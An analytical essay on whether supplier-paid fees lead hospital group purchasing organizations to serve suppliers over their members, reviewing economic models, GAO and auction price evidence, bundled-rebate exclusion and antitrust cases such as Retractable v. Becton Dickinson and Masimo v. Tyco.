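Suppose the outside seller charges ten cents a syringe, contracting costs a hospital $3,116 alone and $1,749 through the GPO, and the small hospital needs 200,000 syringes while the large one needs a million. The GPO charges about 10.14 cents a syringe. The large hospital spends $103,116 in total, the same as it would have spent with the outside seller. The small hospital spends about $22,022, compared with $23,116 with the outside seller. These totals are the same whether the fee is zero, 3 percent or 10 percent.

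The fee can change how the manufacturer and the GPO divide the hospitals' money. In Hu and colleagues' model, the GPO buys at the manufacturer's price minus the fee and resells to its members, keeping the margin. (Real GPOs do not buy and resell, as they acknowledge, but a manufacturer could agree to a similar markup.) When the GPO saves its members a lot of contracting work, a higher fee moves profit from the manufacturer to the GPO. When it saves them little, the manufacturer cancels out the fee by giving a smaller discount, and the GPO only breaks even.

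The trade association does not mention that the fee is harmless in this model because the GPO already charges its members as much as they will pay, so a higher fee gives it no room to charge more. The large hospital gains nothing from membership, and under some conditions it would be better off without the GPO, because the manufacturer would then offer steeper discounts to win the small hospital and the large one would benefit from them too. The model is a reason to doubt that abolishing fees would cut hospitals' costs, but it is not evidence that the GPO is loyal to them.

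Hu and colleagues proved the result for two hospitals and for any number of identical ones, assuming a discount that grows linearly with quantity. They computed examples for other cases, including groups of ten hospitals at 2,500 combinations of fee and contracting savings. The result also held in groups of similar hospitals. But in a group where the largest hospitals needed 14 times as much as the smallest, a GPO with a low fee and large contracting savings sometimes charged so much that only the five smallest hospitals bought through it. Under the model's pricing rule, those five would pay less if the GPO also wanted to keep larger hospitals. A higher fee can give it a reason to keep them, because it earns more on each extra unit. In such a group the fee would affect what members pay, and a higher fee would help the small hospitals.

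### Where the assumptions fail

The two-supplier example breaks the model's assumption that the bidding is over and the GPO has chosen its supplier before the first move. All the harm in the example happens during the bidding, when the GPO turns down B because A pays it more.

A companion paper, Hu and Schwarz's *Controversial Role of GPOs in Healthcare-Product Supply Chains*, models two rival manufacturers. It finds that a GPO makes them compete harder and that abolishing the legal exception for fees would not affect anyone's costs or profits. But in that model the hospitals form the GPO themselves, and it does not seek a profit. The other paper's model has a self-interested GPO but gives it no choice of supplier, so neither model covers the two-supplier example.

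The assumption of fixed demand is reasonable for syringes or gloves, because a hospital uses as many as its patients need. It is less reasonable for an expensive implant if a surgeon could use a different treatment.

The assumption of complete information does more to protect members. Every player in the model knows what the others stand to gain, so a hospital would know about supplier B and could buy from it directly. B would pay no fee on a direct sale and could charge $97.02, which is 88 cents less than members pay for A's gloves after their share of the fee. The hospital would spend an extra $1,367 on contracting, so leaving would save money only if it needed more than about 1,550 boxes. A smaller hospital would stay with the GPO. More worryingly, so would a large one that never learned how low B was willing to go.

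The conclusion depends most on the outside seller's fixed price, since the GPO's price is based on it. According to Hu and colleagues, manufacturers complain that fees force them to charge more for everything, whether or not they sell it through a GPO. If fees raised the outside price of a syringe by 3 percent, the large hospital would pay $3,000 more and the small one $600 more, even if they stayed in the GPO. The model takes the outside price as given, so only price data can show whether fees raise it.

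### When a commission carries useful information

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models the stage that Hu and colleagues leave out, in which suppliers pay to influence a choice between them. In the model, two firms sell different products through one adviser, who knows better than the customer which product is likely to suit the customer's needs. The firms set their commissions, then their prices. The adviser recommends a product, and the customer decides whether to buy it.

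The adviser wants the commission but also has something to lose from bad advice, such as a fine, future business or professional pride. Inderst and Ottaviani call the size of that loss *w*. If the firms pay commissions of *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub>, the adviser recommends A whenever the probability that A is the better match is at least

*q*\* = 1/2 − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)/(2*w*)

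With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. Suppose the gloves from suppliers A and B suit different hospitals, and the GPO keeps 61 cents more per box from A than from B. If a bad match costs the GPO $2 a box, it will recommend A even when A has only a 35 percent chance of being the better choice. If a bad match costs it $1 a box, a 20 percent chance is enough.

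Some tilt of this kind is useful. If A's product is $10 cheaper to make, and the right match is worth $100 more to the customer than the wrong one, then A is the better choice overall whenever it has more than a 45 percent chance of being the right match. An adviser who thinks only about suitability would ignore the cost difference. But a firm with lower costs has a larger margin and can afford a higher commission, which makes the adviser take cost into account. Inderst and Ottaviani credit a similar point to the economist Mark Pauly, who argued in 1979 that kickbacks between doctors could encourage referrals to specialists with lower costs.

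If both firms have the same costs, they pay the same commission and the advice stays unbiased, however little the adviser cares about the customer. If their costs differ and commissions are hidden, the result depends on *w*. An adviser who has a lot to lose from bad advice responds too little to the commission, and the low-cost firm sells less than it should. An adviser who has little to lose responds too much and recommends the low-cost firm's product to customers who would be better off with the other.

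The tilt can go too far because customers cannot see it. If a firm openly raised its commission, customers would trust the recommendation less and pay less for the product, which would discourage the increase. A hidden increase does not have this effect. Disclosure therefore lowers both firms' commissions, but it lowers the low-cost firm's more. This improves advice when the adviser has little to lose from giving bad advice, but can make it worse when the adviser has a lot to lose. Ottaviani drew the same distinction in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, saying that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter. A ban, or a cap so low that both firms pay the same commission, would remove the bias along with the information about costs.

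Disclosure may also leave the adviser less well informed. Customers will pay more for a product when the adviser recommending it is more expert. Competing firms pass that gain on to the adviser if commissions are hidden, which gives the adviser a reason to invest in expertise, but they keep the gain themselves if commissions are disclosed.

An adviser who expects years of commissions also has more to lose by giving bad advice now. In a version of the model where an adviser loses its license after a bad match, commissions rise as the adviser cares less about future income. Inderst and Ottaviani suggest this may happen in newly opened markets. They point to British pensions, where liberalization at the end of the 1980s led to higher commissions and then allegations that advisers had sold people unsuitable plans.

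Inderst and Ottaviani judge outcomes by the total value created, but members care about their own share. In their model, the firms raise prices until they take everything the customer expects to gain, so better advice leaves the customer no better off. Their adviser also does not bargain over prices, which is a GPO's main job. In the original two-supplier example, the gloves are equally good and A is willing to sell for two cents less than B. The GPO could therefore truthfully say that choosing A wastes nothing, even though the choice would cost members 59 cents a box.

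The adviser in this model is careful only because someone may find out that the product was wrong for the customer. Hospitals quickly notice gloves that tear, but they rarely learn of a cheaper bid that their GPO turned down. A GPO funded by supplier fees may therefore protect its members well against bad products but poorly against high prices.

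## Do hospitals pay more or less through buying groups?

Suppliers often require hospitals to keep prices secret, so few researchers have seen what hospitals pay. The limited data suggest that small hospitals can get better prices through a GPO, while large hospitals can often get lower prices on their own. The data provide almost no evidence on whether prices would fall if members, rather than suppliers, paid the GPO.

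### GAO's pilot study

For the Senate's 2002 hearing, GAO collected prices from 18 hospitals in one metropolitan area for pacemakers and for needles with safety features that protect health workers from accidental jabs. Most of the prices were from 2000. For each model, GAO compared the median price under GPO contracts with the median price hospitals had negotiated themselves.

| Purchases compared | Models | GPO price lower | Same price | GPO price higher |
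|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety needles, all hospitals | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pacemakers, all hospitals | 41 | 13 | 3 | 25 |
| Pacemakers, medium-sized hospitals (200 to 499 beds) | 25 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Pacemakers, large hospitals (500 beds or more) | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The GPO price for needles was 1 to 5 percent higher. For pacemakers, the GPO price ranged from 26 percent lower to 39 percent higher. The four small hospitals always paid less for pacemakers with a GPO contract, but only by 1 to 6 percent.

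Large GPOs did not consistently get better prices than smaller ones. They got lower prices for 18 of 19 needle models but only 5 of 18 pacemaker models. One possible reason is that physicians like to choose pacemakers themselves, so even a large GPO cannot promise a maker much extra business.

These results rest on very few hospitals. Only 15 percent had bought any safety needle outside their GPO contracts, which means three hospitals at most. Some of the pacemaker comparisons also involved only two or three.

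The prices leave out money that hospitals got back later. If a GPO collected a 3 percent fee and returned 70 percent of it to the hospital, the real price would be 2.1 percent lower. That would erase the smaller gaps for needles, but not a 39 percent gap for a pacemaker. Suppliers' rebates are missing too, though hospitals could receive those whether or not they used a GPO contract.

Commitment terms also make the comparison harder. According to GAO, a hospital that buys a quarter of its cardiac stents from one maker may pay nearly three times as much per stent as a hospital that buys all of its stents from that maker. A hospital that got a better price on its own may therefore have promised the maker more of its business, and GAO's medians do not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of leaving the GPO contract.

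GAO described the pilot as a test of whether it could collect such data, and it planned a broader study. In July 2003 it again promised to examine how much hospitals benefit from GPOs. But in 2014 GAO listed five reports on GPOs from 2002 to 2012, and none was a larger price study. It is unclear why the broader study never appeared, but it would have been difficult. In the pilot, GAO could compare the two ways of buying for only six of the 196 models of safety needle that the 18 hospitals had bought. Federal Trade Commission staff also told GAO that a rigorous economic analysis of the industry faced significant methodological problems.

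Senator Chuck Grassley asked GAO for research on how GPOs affect prices. GAO reviewed the published literature instead of collecting new prices, and later said it had found no peer-reviewed study that analyzed price data. Grassley concluded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley: Independent Assessment Needed* (2010) that nobody had the data to verify GPOs' effect "one way or another".

### Asking for bids a second time

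The largest set of prices came from MEMdata, a broker that helps hospitals buy equipment. A hospital sends MEMdata the price it has been offered under its GPO contract. MEMdata invites bids from suppliers outside the contract, and the original supplier may lower its own bid. The hospital then chooses among the offers. MEMdata charges only a percentage of what the hospital saves.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Aftermarket Transactions by Hospitals* (2012), Litan, Singer and Birkenbach analyzed 8,110 of these auctions from 2001 to 2010. The auctions were for capital equipment, meaning items that should last more than a year, and ranged from a $29.95 thermometer to a $2.8 million radiation therapy system. The GPO price averaged $81,436. After an average of 2.7 rival bids, the winning price averaged $73,990, or $7,446 less.

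Litan and colleagues put the average saving at "approximately 10 to 14 percent". This range combines two averages: 10 percent across all auctions, and 14 percent across only the 76.9 percent of auctions in which the price fell. They argue that an unchanged price may come with a benefit such as free shipping, and that a higher price usually means a data error or a better product. Even so, a hospital deciding whether to hold a second auction should expect 10 percent, because it cannot know in advance whether the auction will lower the price.

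They also report an average saving of 15 percent for 2010. This probably does not show that GPO prices were getting worse. Once their statistical analysis accounted for the number of bids, the type of equipment and other differences, savings in 2010 were almost the same as in 2001. (That analysis left out auctions with extreme values.)

Competition explained some of the variation. The first rival bid raised the saving by 1.7 percentage points and the next by 1.5. The saving was also 4 points larger when the GPO contract offered only one supplier. Part of that difference arises because Litan and colleagues measured the saving against the cheaper supplier's price when the contract offered two. But the difference also fits their explanation that a lone supplier has less reason to offer a low price.

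The 10 percent figure probably overstates what hospitals saved. About 40 percent of the records had no winning price, so Litan and colleagues used the lowest bid from a supplier outside the GPO contract. The hospital may have rejected that bid because the product was worse, or stayed with its original supplier. If calculated savings averaged 10 percent both in these records and in the rest, but every hospital with a missing price actually paid the GPO price, the true average would be 6 percent. This is an extreme case, but the data cannot rule it out.

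The savings also do not account for MEMdata's charge or the penalties that hospitals often face for buying outside a GPO contract, which can include higher prices on other products or having to pay back earlier rebates. On the other hand, many hospitals had already negotiated a better price before they came to MEMdata, which left less to save.

Another problem is that hospitals chose which purchases to put up for bids again. These purchases may not have been typical, even though Litan and colleagues show that the hospitals were typical of American hospitals in size and revenue. A hospital would naturally start with equipment that seemed overpriced. Litan and colleagues reply that hospitals have no benchmark for spotting a bad price, and that over 20 percent of auctions saved nothing. But a hospital can guess which prices are too high without a benchmark, and good guesses might produce a success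 rate of 77 percent.

Even if the 10 percent were exact, it would not measure the harm from supplier-paid fees. Litan and colleagues describe their paper as the first to examine the effect of GPO financing, because MEMdata does not earn more when the price is higher. But MEMdata also asked for bids after the GPO had set a price, for a hospital that was ready to buy a particular machine. Those bids might have been lower than the GPO's price even if the GPO had taken no money from suppliers.

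Litan and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their findings support reform only to the extent that the broker's pay explains the savings. Checking whether GPOs with higher fees got worse prices would have been a better test, but MEMdata kept no electronic record of which GPO had negotiated each original price.

### The GPOs' reply

*GPOs and the Health Care Supply Chain* (Johnston and Rooney, 2013) replied to Litan and colleagues in the same law journal. Rooney was president of the GPOs' trade association. Johnston and Rooney asked for the study's data, but a confidentiality agreement with MEMdata prevented its release, so they argued against the study without the data.

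Both sides had backers with a stake in the dispute. According to Johnston and Rooney, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a longtime opponent of GPOs, funded an earlier version of the study in 2010. GAO reports that the association also paid for the data. Device makers have little interest in lower prices for their own products, but small ones complain that GPOs keep them away from hospitals. No outsider has been able to check the prices in the data, though the funding does not make them wrong.

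Johnston and Rooney's best argument is that a hospital asking for bids on one scanner offers the winner a certain sale, while a GPO usually negotiates before anyone knows how many scanners, if any, its members will buy. Suppliers would therefore offer the hospital a lower price even if the GPO bargained perfectly. A rival supplier may also accept an unusually low price to make its first sale to a hospital.

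This argument fits what buyers and sellers told GAO in 2010. Two of the six hospitals it interviewed, and all five suppliers, said prices had sometimes risen when GPOs signed contracts with several suppliers instead of one. To get lower prices, hospitals negotiated directly with suppliers and sometimes promised to buy a certain volume. Most of those who described this practice said hospitals used the GPO's price as their starting point. The interviews were too few to represent the industry, but they suggest that the prices hospitals negotiate themselves depend partly on the prices GPOs negotiated first.

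Johnston and Rooney also object that the study ignored the fees that GPOs return to hospitals. They are right, but the amounts are small. The six largest GPOs' average fees in 2008 were between 1.22 and 2.25 percent of purchases. Even if a GPO returned all of a 2.25 percent fee, a 10 percent saving would shrink only to about 8 percent.

They are also right that capital equipment differs from everyday supplies. They estimate that it makes up about 20 percent of what hospitals buy through GPOs. Unlike a box of gloves, a scanner can come with many options and a service contract, all open to bargaining. Litan and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to ordinary supplies or drugs.

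Other parts of the reply are weaker. Johnston and Rooney argue that a GPO always earns less in an uncompetitive market. In their example, a monopolist raises the price from 1 to 2 and the quantity falls from 1 to 0.5. They conclude that revenue falls to 0.5, but it stays at 1 (2 times 0.5), so the GPO's percentage fee would bring in as much as before. They also cite a federal appeals court that faulted an expert report by one of the study's authors for lacking evidence. That report, from an antitrust case about a device maker's contract, did not concern these auctions.

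A later model gives a different reason to doubt the auction savings. In *The Impact of Custom Contracting and the Infomediary Role of Healthcare GPOs*, Saha, Seidmann and Tilson (2019) modeled hospitals that can use a GPO's price as a benchmark and then negotiate their own contracts with the same suppliers. They proved that only smaller hospitals then benefit from pooled demand, while larger ones gain mainly from learning the GPO's price. In the model, suppliers can earn higher profits, and no hospital saves more than it would if the GPO banned such contracts.

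The apparent savings can therefore mislead. A supplier that would offer a GPO a scanner for $92,000 as a final price might quote $100,000 if it expects hospitals to bargain again, then later agree to $92,000. The hospital would record a saving of 8 percent but pay the same $92,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown how much of MEMdata's 10 percent arose this way. But if suppliers do hold back their best prices, the discount in a second auction is a poor measure of how badly the GPO bargained.

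### What hospitals and the industry report

Most of the evidence in GPOs' favor comes from what hospitals report. For a study published in 2008, Lawton Burns and Andrew Lee surveyed about 5,000 purchasing managers who belonged to seven large purchasing groups or to a professional society, and 16 percent answered. Those managers said that GPOs lowered prices, reduced the cost of contracting and brought in money through rebates and dividends. As GAO notes, Burns and Lee found little sign that the low response had biased the results, but they measured managers' perceptions, not actual savings. Johnston and Rooney nevertheless cite their paper for the claim that GPOs save 10 to 15 percent.

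The GPOs' trade association also paid for two national estimates. In 2009, Eugene Schneller used savings that hospitals reported in a survey to estimate that GPOs saved hospitals up to $36 billion a year. GAO points out that Schneller did not give the response rate or explain how the hospitals were chosen, and that hospitals calculated their savings in different ways. Small hospitals were underrepresented, which may have lowered the estimate if they gain the most from GPOs.

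Goldenberg and King put the savings for 2008 at up to $64 billion. They took the 10 to 18 percent that hospitals said they saved and applied it to national spending. The result depends heavily on how much hospitals buy through GPOs. Litan and colleagues cite $246 billion to $275 billion for 2007, from Goldenberg and King's report. But the six largest GPOs told GAO that their members bought $108.7 billion of products in 2008. These GPOs handled almost 90 percent of hospitals' GPO purchases, which implies a total of about $120 billion. Eighteen percent of that is about $22 billion, roughly a third of the $64 billion. Some of the difference may come from buyers other than hospitals, such as nursing homes.

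The device makers' association funded its own estimate, by Hal Singer, of how federal spending would change if Congress ended the exception that allows supplier-paid fees. GAO found that Singer's estimate had the same basic weakness as Goldenberg and King's, because it also applied assumptions to national spending figures.

Individual cases can favor either side. Litan and colleagues cite a Los Angeles Times investigation of the University of California's drug contract with Novation, then the largest GPO. A group of cancer doctors at the university's Los Angeles campus had negotiated with suppliers themselves and beaten the contract's prices by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The case shows that a GPO can miss a better deal, but not how often that happens. A few doctors who use the same drugs can promise a supplier their business more easily than a national group can.

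The trade association has claimed much more than this evidence supports. HSCA (2010) asserted that all independent studies, including GAO's, "have found that GPOs save hospitals money", but GAO's pilot had found the opposite for most of the models it compared. HSCA's *GAO Report on GPOs Details Cost Savings* (2010) added that all the literature GAO had reviewed confirmed lower prices. GAO had in fact found only one peer-reviewed article, the survey by Burns and Lee, and described the rest as mainly anecdotal. Litan and colleagues also misreport the pilot, giving the 1 to 5 percent difference as the result for both needles and pacemakers when it applied only to needles.

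### The comparison that would test the fee

Much of the dispute comes from treating three comparisons as if they were one.

| Comparison | What it can show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through a GPO or having no GPO at all | Whether GPOs save hospitals money | Burns and Lee's survey and the industry's estimates, which rely on hospitals' own reports |
| The GPO's price or the price after more bargaining | Whether a hospital can improve on the GPO's price | GAO's pilot and the auctions that Litan and colleagues studied |
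| A GPO paid by suppliers or a GPO paid by members | Whether the fee raises prices | Almost none |

Almost all the hospitals in GAO's pilot were GPO members, so the pilot does not belong in the first row. Those that bought on their own could still have used the GPO's price in their negotiations, which a hospital in a world without GPOs could not do.

A GPO can save its members money even if a second auction would save them more. Suppose a scanner would cost $110,000 if GPOs did not exist, costs $100,000 through a GPO, and falls to $90,000 after a second auction. The GPO's defenders can truthfully say that it saves hospitals 9 percent, and its critics can truthfully say that hospitals could save another 10 percent. Neither figure establishes what price a GPO funded by its members would have negotiated. It might have been $100,000 or $95,000.

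For its 2014 report, GAO searched 28 databases and found only one study with data on the effects of the fee. That study, by Litan and colleagues, does not include a GPO paid by its members. GAO concluded that there was too little evidence to judge the fee's effect on prices.

Comparing a GPO's contracts with those hospitals negotiate themselves would not settle the question either. Hospitals and suppliers told GAO that some GPOs also collect fees on purchases made under the hospitals' own contracts, sometimes without taking part in the negotiations.

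A fair test would compare prices for the same product, with the same commitment terms, at GPOs that are paid differently. It would also subtract the fees the GPO returns to members and add any dues they pay. The few GPOs funded by their customers could provide one side of the comparison, though they may serve different kinds of hospitals.

Researchers could also compare contracts with and without fees within a single GPO. Two of the six GPOs that GAO questioned in 2010 had some contracts with no fee. If their prices on those contracts were closer to what hospitals could get in a second auction than their prices on other contracts, that would suggest the fee does harm. But a supplier with few competitors can more easily refuse to pay a fee and can also charge more, so a simple comparison could hide any harm the fee does.

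## Can suppliers use a buying group to shut out rivals?

Price comparisons like GAO's cover only products that hospitals bought. If a GPO contract keeps a cheaper or better device out of hospitals, these comparisons don't measure the loss. Small device makers say that dominant suppliers use GPO contracts this way. Economists have replied that a group's promise to buy from one seller also makes sellers cut their prices.

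### How a discount can keep a rival out

Under a sole-source contract, the GPO lists only one supplier of a product, but a hospital may still be free to buy from someone else. Bloch, Perlman and Brown, who were lawyers for Novation, stress this difference between sole-source and exclusive contracts in *An Analysis of Group Purchasing Organizations' Contracting Practices Under the Antitrust Laws*. The difference disappears if the hospital has also promised to buy through the GPO. Elhauge (2002), in *The Exclusion of Competition for Hospital Sales Through Group Purchasing Organizations*, found such a promise in Premier's 1996 purchasing policy. Members could use other GPOs only for supplies that Premier did not offer, and a committee could recommend expelling members that refused to comply. Premier's lawyer answered that members could still buy from other suppliers once they had met their commitment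 percentage.

Elhauge is a Harvard law professor. The small device makers' association paid for his initial work, and he finished the report unpaid.

Commitment terms work through the price, and they are hardest on small firms that can't supply everything a hospital needs. Suppose a hospital needs 200,000 syringes at ten cents each, and the maker refunds 10 percent if it supplies at least 90 percent of them. Buying them all from that maker costs the hospital $18,000. A new firm offers a better syringe but can supply only 60,000. If the hospital takes them, it loses the rebate and pays the old maker $14,000 for the other 140,000. To keep the hospital's total at $18,000, the new firm can charge no more than $4,000, or about 6.7 cents a syringe. A firm able to supply all 200,000 would only have to match nine cents.

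Bloch and colleagues defend discounts based on a hospital's share of purchases because small hospitals can earn them too. A hospital that uses 500,000 bandages a year can't reach a threshold of 800,000, but it can buy 80 percent of its bandages from one supplier. Elhauge argues that these discounts can't simply reflect the savings from filling large orders, because a 90 percent threshold may mean 1,000 units at one hospital and 10,000 at another.

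Bundled discounts raise the barrier further. Elhauge describes a Novation program that gave a hospital an extra rebate of 5 to 7 percent if it bought at least 95 percent of its needs in twelve product categories from five chosen vendors. Suppose the hospital spends $1 million a year in each category and the rebate is 5 percent:

1. Staying in the program earns the hospital $600,000 a year.
2. If it moves one category to a rival, it loses the rebate on all twelve.
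3. The rival must therefore charge $400,000 or less for goods that now cost $1 million, a discount of 60 percent. With a 7 percent rebate, the discount would have to be 84 percent.

The program ran for five years, and a hospital that broke its commitment had to repay the rebates it had received. After two years, leaving would cost this hospital $1.2 million in past rebates and $1.8 million in future ones. That $3 million equals everything it would spend in the category over the remaining three years. From then on, it would lose money by switching even if the rival's product were free.

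In general, with *n* categories of equal size, a rebate rate *r* and *t* years gone of a contract lasting *T* years, the rival must offer a discount of

*n* × *r* × *T*/(*T* − *t*)

The result depends on how much the hospital spends in the rival's category. If that category made up half of the hospital's $12 million, a 10 percent discount would be enough at the start. The rebate also benefits a hospital that is happy with all five vendors, which gains $600,000 a year.

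A commitment of 95 percent leaves the hospital free to buy 5 percent elsewhere, but Elhauge doubts this helps rivals much. Hospitals prefer to use one model of a device throughout the building because this reduces medical errors. The Novation program also barred participating hospitals from joining evaluations of competing products.

### Why hospitals might sign anyway

Elhauge argues that each hospital can have good reason to accept terms that harm them all. Suppose a syringe costs eight cents while two makers compete and ten cents if one of them fails. The dominant maker offers half a cent off each syringe to any hospital that promises to buy only from it. One hospital among hundreds has almost no effect on whether the weaker maker survives, so it saves half a cent by signing, whatever the others do. If they all sign, the weaker maker fails and they all pay 9.5 cents instead of eight.

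A GPO should be able to prevent this by refusing the offer on behalf of thousands of hospitals. Elhauge argues that it has little incentive to do so, because it collects a percentage of the higher price and pays none of it. He also cites press reports and a securities filing showing that GPOs had received stock or warrants from suppliers they favored. If a GPO merely passes the offer on and lets each hospital decide whether to commit, its members are in the same position as they would be without an agent.

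The greatest harm, in his view, is that some products never get developed. Suppose a new device costs $100 million to develop, has a 50 percent chance of working, and would earn $300,000 from each of 1,000 hospitals. The expected income is $150 million, so investors will fund it. If contracts close 71 percent of the hospitals to newcomers, the expected income drops to $43.5 million and investors won't fund it.

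Elhauge's estimates of the total harm are much weaker. He puts the overcharge at $1.6 billion to $6 billion a year, on $20 billion of committed purchases. He bases the lower figure on the effect of extra competitors on airline fares. For the higher one, he assumes that every committed purchase was overpriced by 30 percent, the price gap that one excluded manufacturer reported for its own product.

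### Why a promise to one seller can lower prices

Marvel and Yang (2008), in *Group purchasing, nonlinear tariffs, and oligopoly*, view share-based discounts much more favorably. In their model, two firms sell competing products to buyers whose tastes range evenly from one brand to the other. Suppose a syringe costs eight cents to make, and the hospitals with the strongest tastes value their favorite brand two cents more than the other. If hospitals buy separately, they pay ten cents, because a price cut would win over only the few hospitals that hardly care which brand they buy.

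A group lets each firm offer prices that depend on its share of the whole order. Neither firm can then earn more than the group would lose by doing without it. If the group bought only one brand, some hospitals would get syringes that suit them less, an average loss of half a cent a syringe. Each firm can therefore earn at most half a cent for every syringe the group buys, so the average price is at most nine cents.

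A buying group can do even better by promising to buy everything from one firm. O'Brien and Shaffer (1997), in *Nonlinear Supply Contracts, Exclusive Dealing, and Equilibrium Market Foreclosure*, study two manufacturers that sell through a single retailer and find that the manufacturers do worse when one of them is shut out than when the retailer buys from both. In Dana's model, a group that commits to one seller pays only what it costs that seller to make another unit. In the syringe example, the price would be eight cents. Even after adding half a cent for the hospitals that get the wrong brand, the group does better than if it bought both.

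These models leave out most of what worries Elhauge. Marvel and Yang explicitly assume that a GPO serves its members, and set aside the possibility that a supplier pays it to exclude a rival. Both firms in their model are already in the market, and their unit costs stay the same however little they sell, so losing orders cannot make a firm less efficient. The result also requires each product to appeal to a substantial share of buyers.

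Marvel and Yang even conclude that such discounts encourage innovation, because a firm that improves its product has more to gain. That seems right for a firm that can bid for the whole order, but the incentive is little help to a newcomer with one product and no factory yet.

### What separates the two cases

In the theory of exclusive buying, sellers compete before the group commits. A sole-source contract awarded after open bidding is therefore the result of competition, even though it ends competition for a while. Bloch and colleagues write that Novation posted its bidding calendar online and let any supplier bid. But open bidding protects members only if the best offer can win. A firm that sells one product cannot match a rebate that covers twelve, and a GPO may not want the cheapest bid if it earns more from another bidder's fee.

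Contract length matters because a supplier with a better product may have to wait for the next round of bidding. Elhauge found commitments of five to seven years. By 2012, the five largest GPOs had all told GAO that most of their new contracts ran for three years and that they did not bundle unrelated products. If they described their contract lengths accurately, a new supplier now has a much shorter wait than in the 1990s.

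Even a long contract can be fairly harmless if a hospital can leave early without repaying years of rebates. To survive, a rival also needs enough customers outside these contracts. Elhauge cites trade figures for 1999 in which committed programs covered all $12 billion of purchases through Premier, but only $5 billion of the $13.1 billion through Novation.

### Retractable Technologies and the safety syringe

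Retractable Technologies makes the VanishPoint, a syringe whose needle withdraws into the barrel after an injection, which protects nurses from accidental jabs. It cost more than an ordinary syringe, and the company said it could not cut the price because GPO contracts kept it from selling enough syringes. The company also said that Novation finally agreed to offer the product only under Novation's own brand, at a price 270 percent higher than Retractable wanted to charge.

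In 2001 the company sued Becton Dickinson (BD), the leading syringe maker. According to Bloch and colleagues, the suit also named another large manufacturer and the two largest GPOs, and alleged a conspiracy to monopolize the market. BD settled in July 2004 for $100 million. The payment shows that BD thought the suit was dangerous, but it does not prove that any GPO had conspired with BD.

Retractable sued BD again three years later. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the trial in *Retractable Technologies, Incorporated v. Becton Dickinson & Company* (2016). Retractable challenged BD's sole-source contracts, loyalty discounts and market-share rebates. More than a dozen buyers testified for BD that they had remained free to choose other syringes. The jury rejected eleven of the twelve antitrust claims and awarded no damages for the contracts.

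On the twelfth claim, the jury found that BD had tried to monopolize safety syringes by deception, including falsely advertising the "world's sharpest needle". The damages came to $340 million after tripling. The appeals court reversed this part of the verdict because false advertising and patent infringement did not amount to an antitrust violation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Retractable Technologies, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co*, 2017). BD's law firm, Paul, Weiss (2019), reported that Retractable also lost its claim to BD's profits from the advertising.

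The verdict is good evidence that such contracts do not always lock hospitals in. However, it covered 2004 to 2010, after the Senate hearings had led GPOs to revise their codes of conduct, so it is weak evidence about the earlier contracts that Elhauge described. In 2010 Retractable had 6 percent of the safety syringe market and BD had 49 percent. Exclusion might explain some of that gap, but so might the design of Retractable's syringe, which has a fixed needle and is therefore unsuitable for several hospital uses.

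### Masimo and the pulse oximeter

Masimo had more success against Tyco over pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. A sensor on the patient's body sends a signal to a monitor. Tyco had by far the most monitors in hospitals, and until November 2003 a patent prevented other firms from making sensors that worked with them. Tyco's share discounts therefore discouraged hospitals from replacing even some of their monitors. If a hospital with 100 Tyco monitors replaced 20 of them with Masimo's, it would still need Tyco sensors for the other 80, and it could lose its discount on those sensors.

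In March 2005 a jury found that Tyco had broken the antitrust laws. The jury awarded Masimo $140 million before tripling, according to Marvel and Yang. The judge later upheld the findings on share discounts and sole-source contracts, threw out the finding on bundles and set new damages of $14.5 million, or $43.5 million after tripling. According to the Central District of California's *Order Granting Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2007), the judge redid the damages because Masimo's calculation could not separate the harm done by each practice and because Tyco's sole-source contracts with Novation had "only minimal anticompetitive effects".

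The Ninth Circuit appeals court affirmed all of this in *Masimo Corp. v. Tyco Health Care Group, L.P.* (2009), a decision that does not bind later courts. The judges saw some truth in Masimo's complaint about bundles, because hospitals had to buy 90 to 95 percent of their needs from Tyco to keep the discount. But Masimo had not shown that the bundles closed off a substantial share of the market. A bundle can therefore work much as Elhauge describes and still be legal.

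Hospitals that sued Tyco lost. They had bought sensors after the patent expired, when generic makers planned to charge $5.75 to $7.50 and Tyco's sensors averaged just over $10. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Allied Orthopedic Appliances Inc. v. Tyco Health Care Group LP* (2010) that a hospital could give up Tyco's discount at any time and buy the cheaper sensors. It distinguished Masimo's case because hospitals with Tyco monitors had no other source of sensors at the time, and because the sole-source contracts had obliged GPO members to buy a set percentage from Tyco. Tyco's share of new monitor sales also fell from over 60 percent in 2005 to 35 percent in 2006, which suggests that hospitals could leave.

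Masimo's victory established that a supplier can use contracts made through GPOs to exclude a rival illegally. The case did not show that the GPOs betrayed their members, because only Tyco and a related company were defendants, and antitrust law deals with harm to competition rather than an agent's loyalty. The Federal Trade Commission told GAO in 2014 that it had taken no enforcement action over GPOs' conduct in the previous ten years.

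A document that Elhauge quotes gives more direct evidence about a GPO. In May 1999, Premier's technology unit judged Masimo's product better than Tyco's and recommended a one-year exception to Premier's exclusive contract with Tyco. Premier took two years to evaluate the product and then refused the exception. Masimo says Premier never asked about its price, which was over 30 percent lower. Premier's lawyer disputed Elhauge's account and said the unit had only recommended testing the product. If Elhauge's reading is right, Premier turned down a device that its own experts preferred, and most of its members would never have known.

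### When the price is too low

Critics accuse GPOs of pushing prices too low for generic injectable drugs. Several firms may make the same drug, so a GPO can easily award the contract to the lowest bidder. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Health and Human Services sought public comment on whether GPOs and drug wholesalers were contributing to shortages. The GPOs' trade association blames shortages mainly on manufacturing and quality problems, and argues that group contracts help by giving manufacturers predictable demand.

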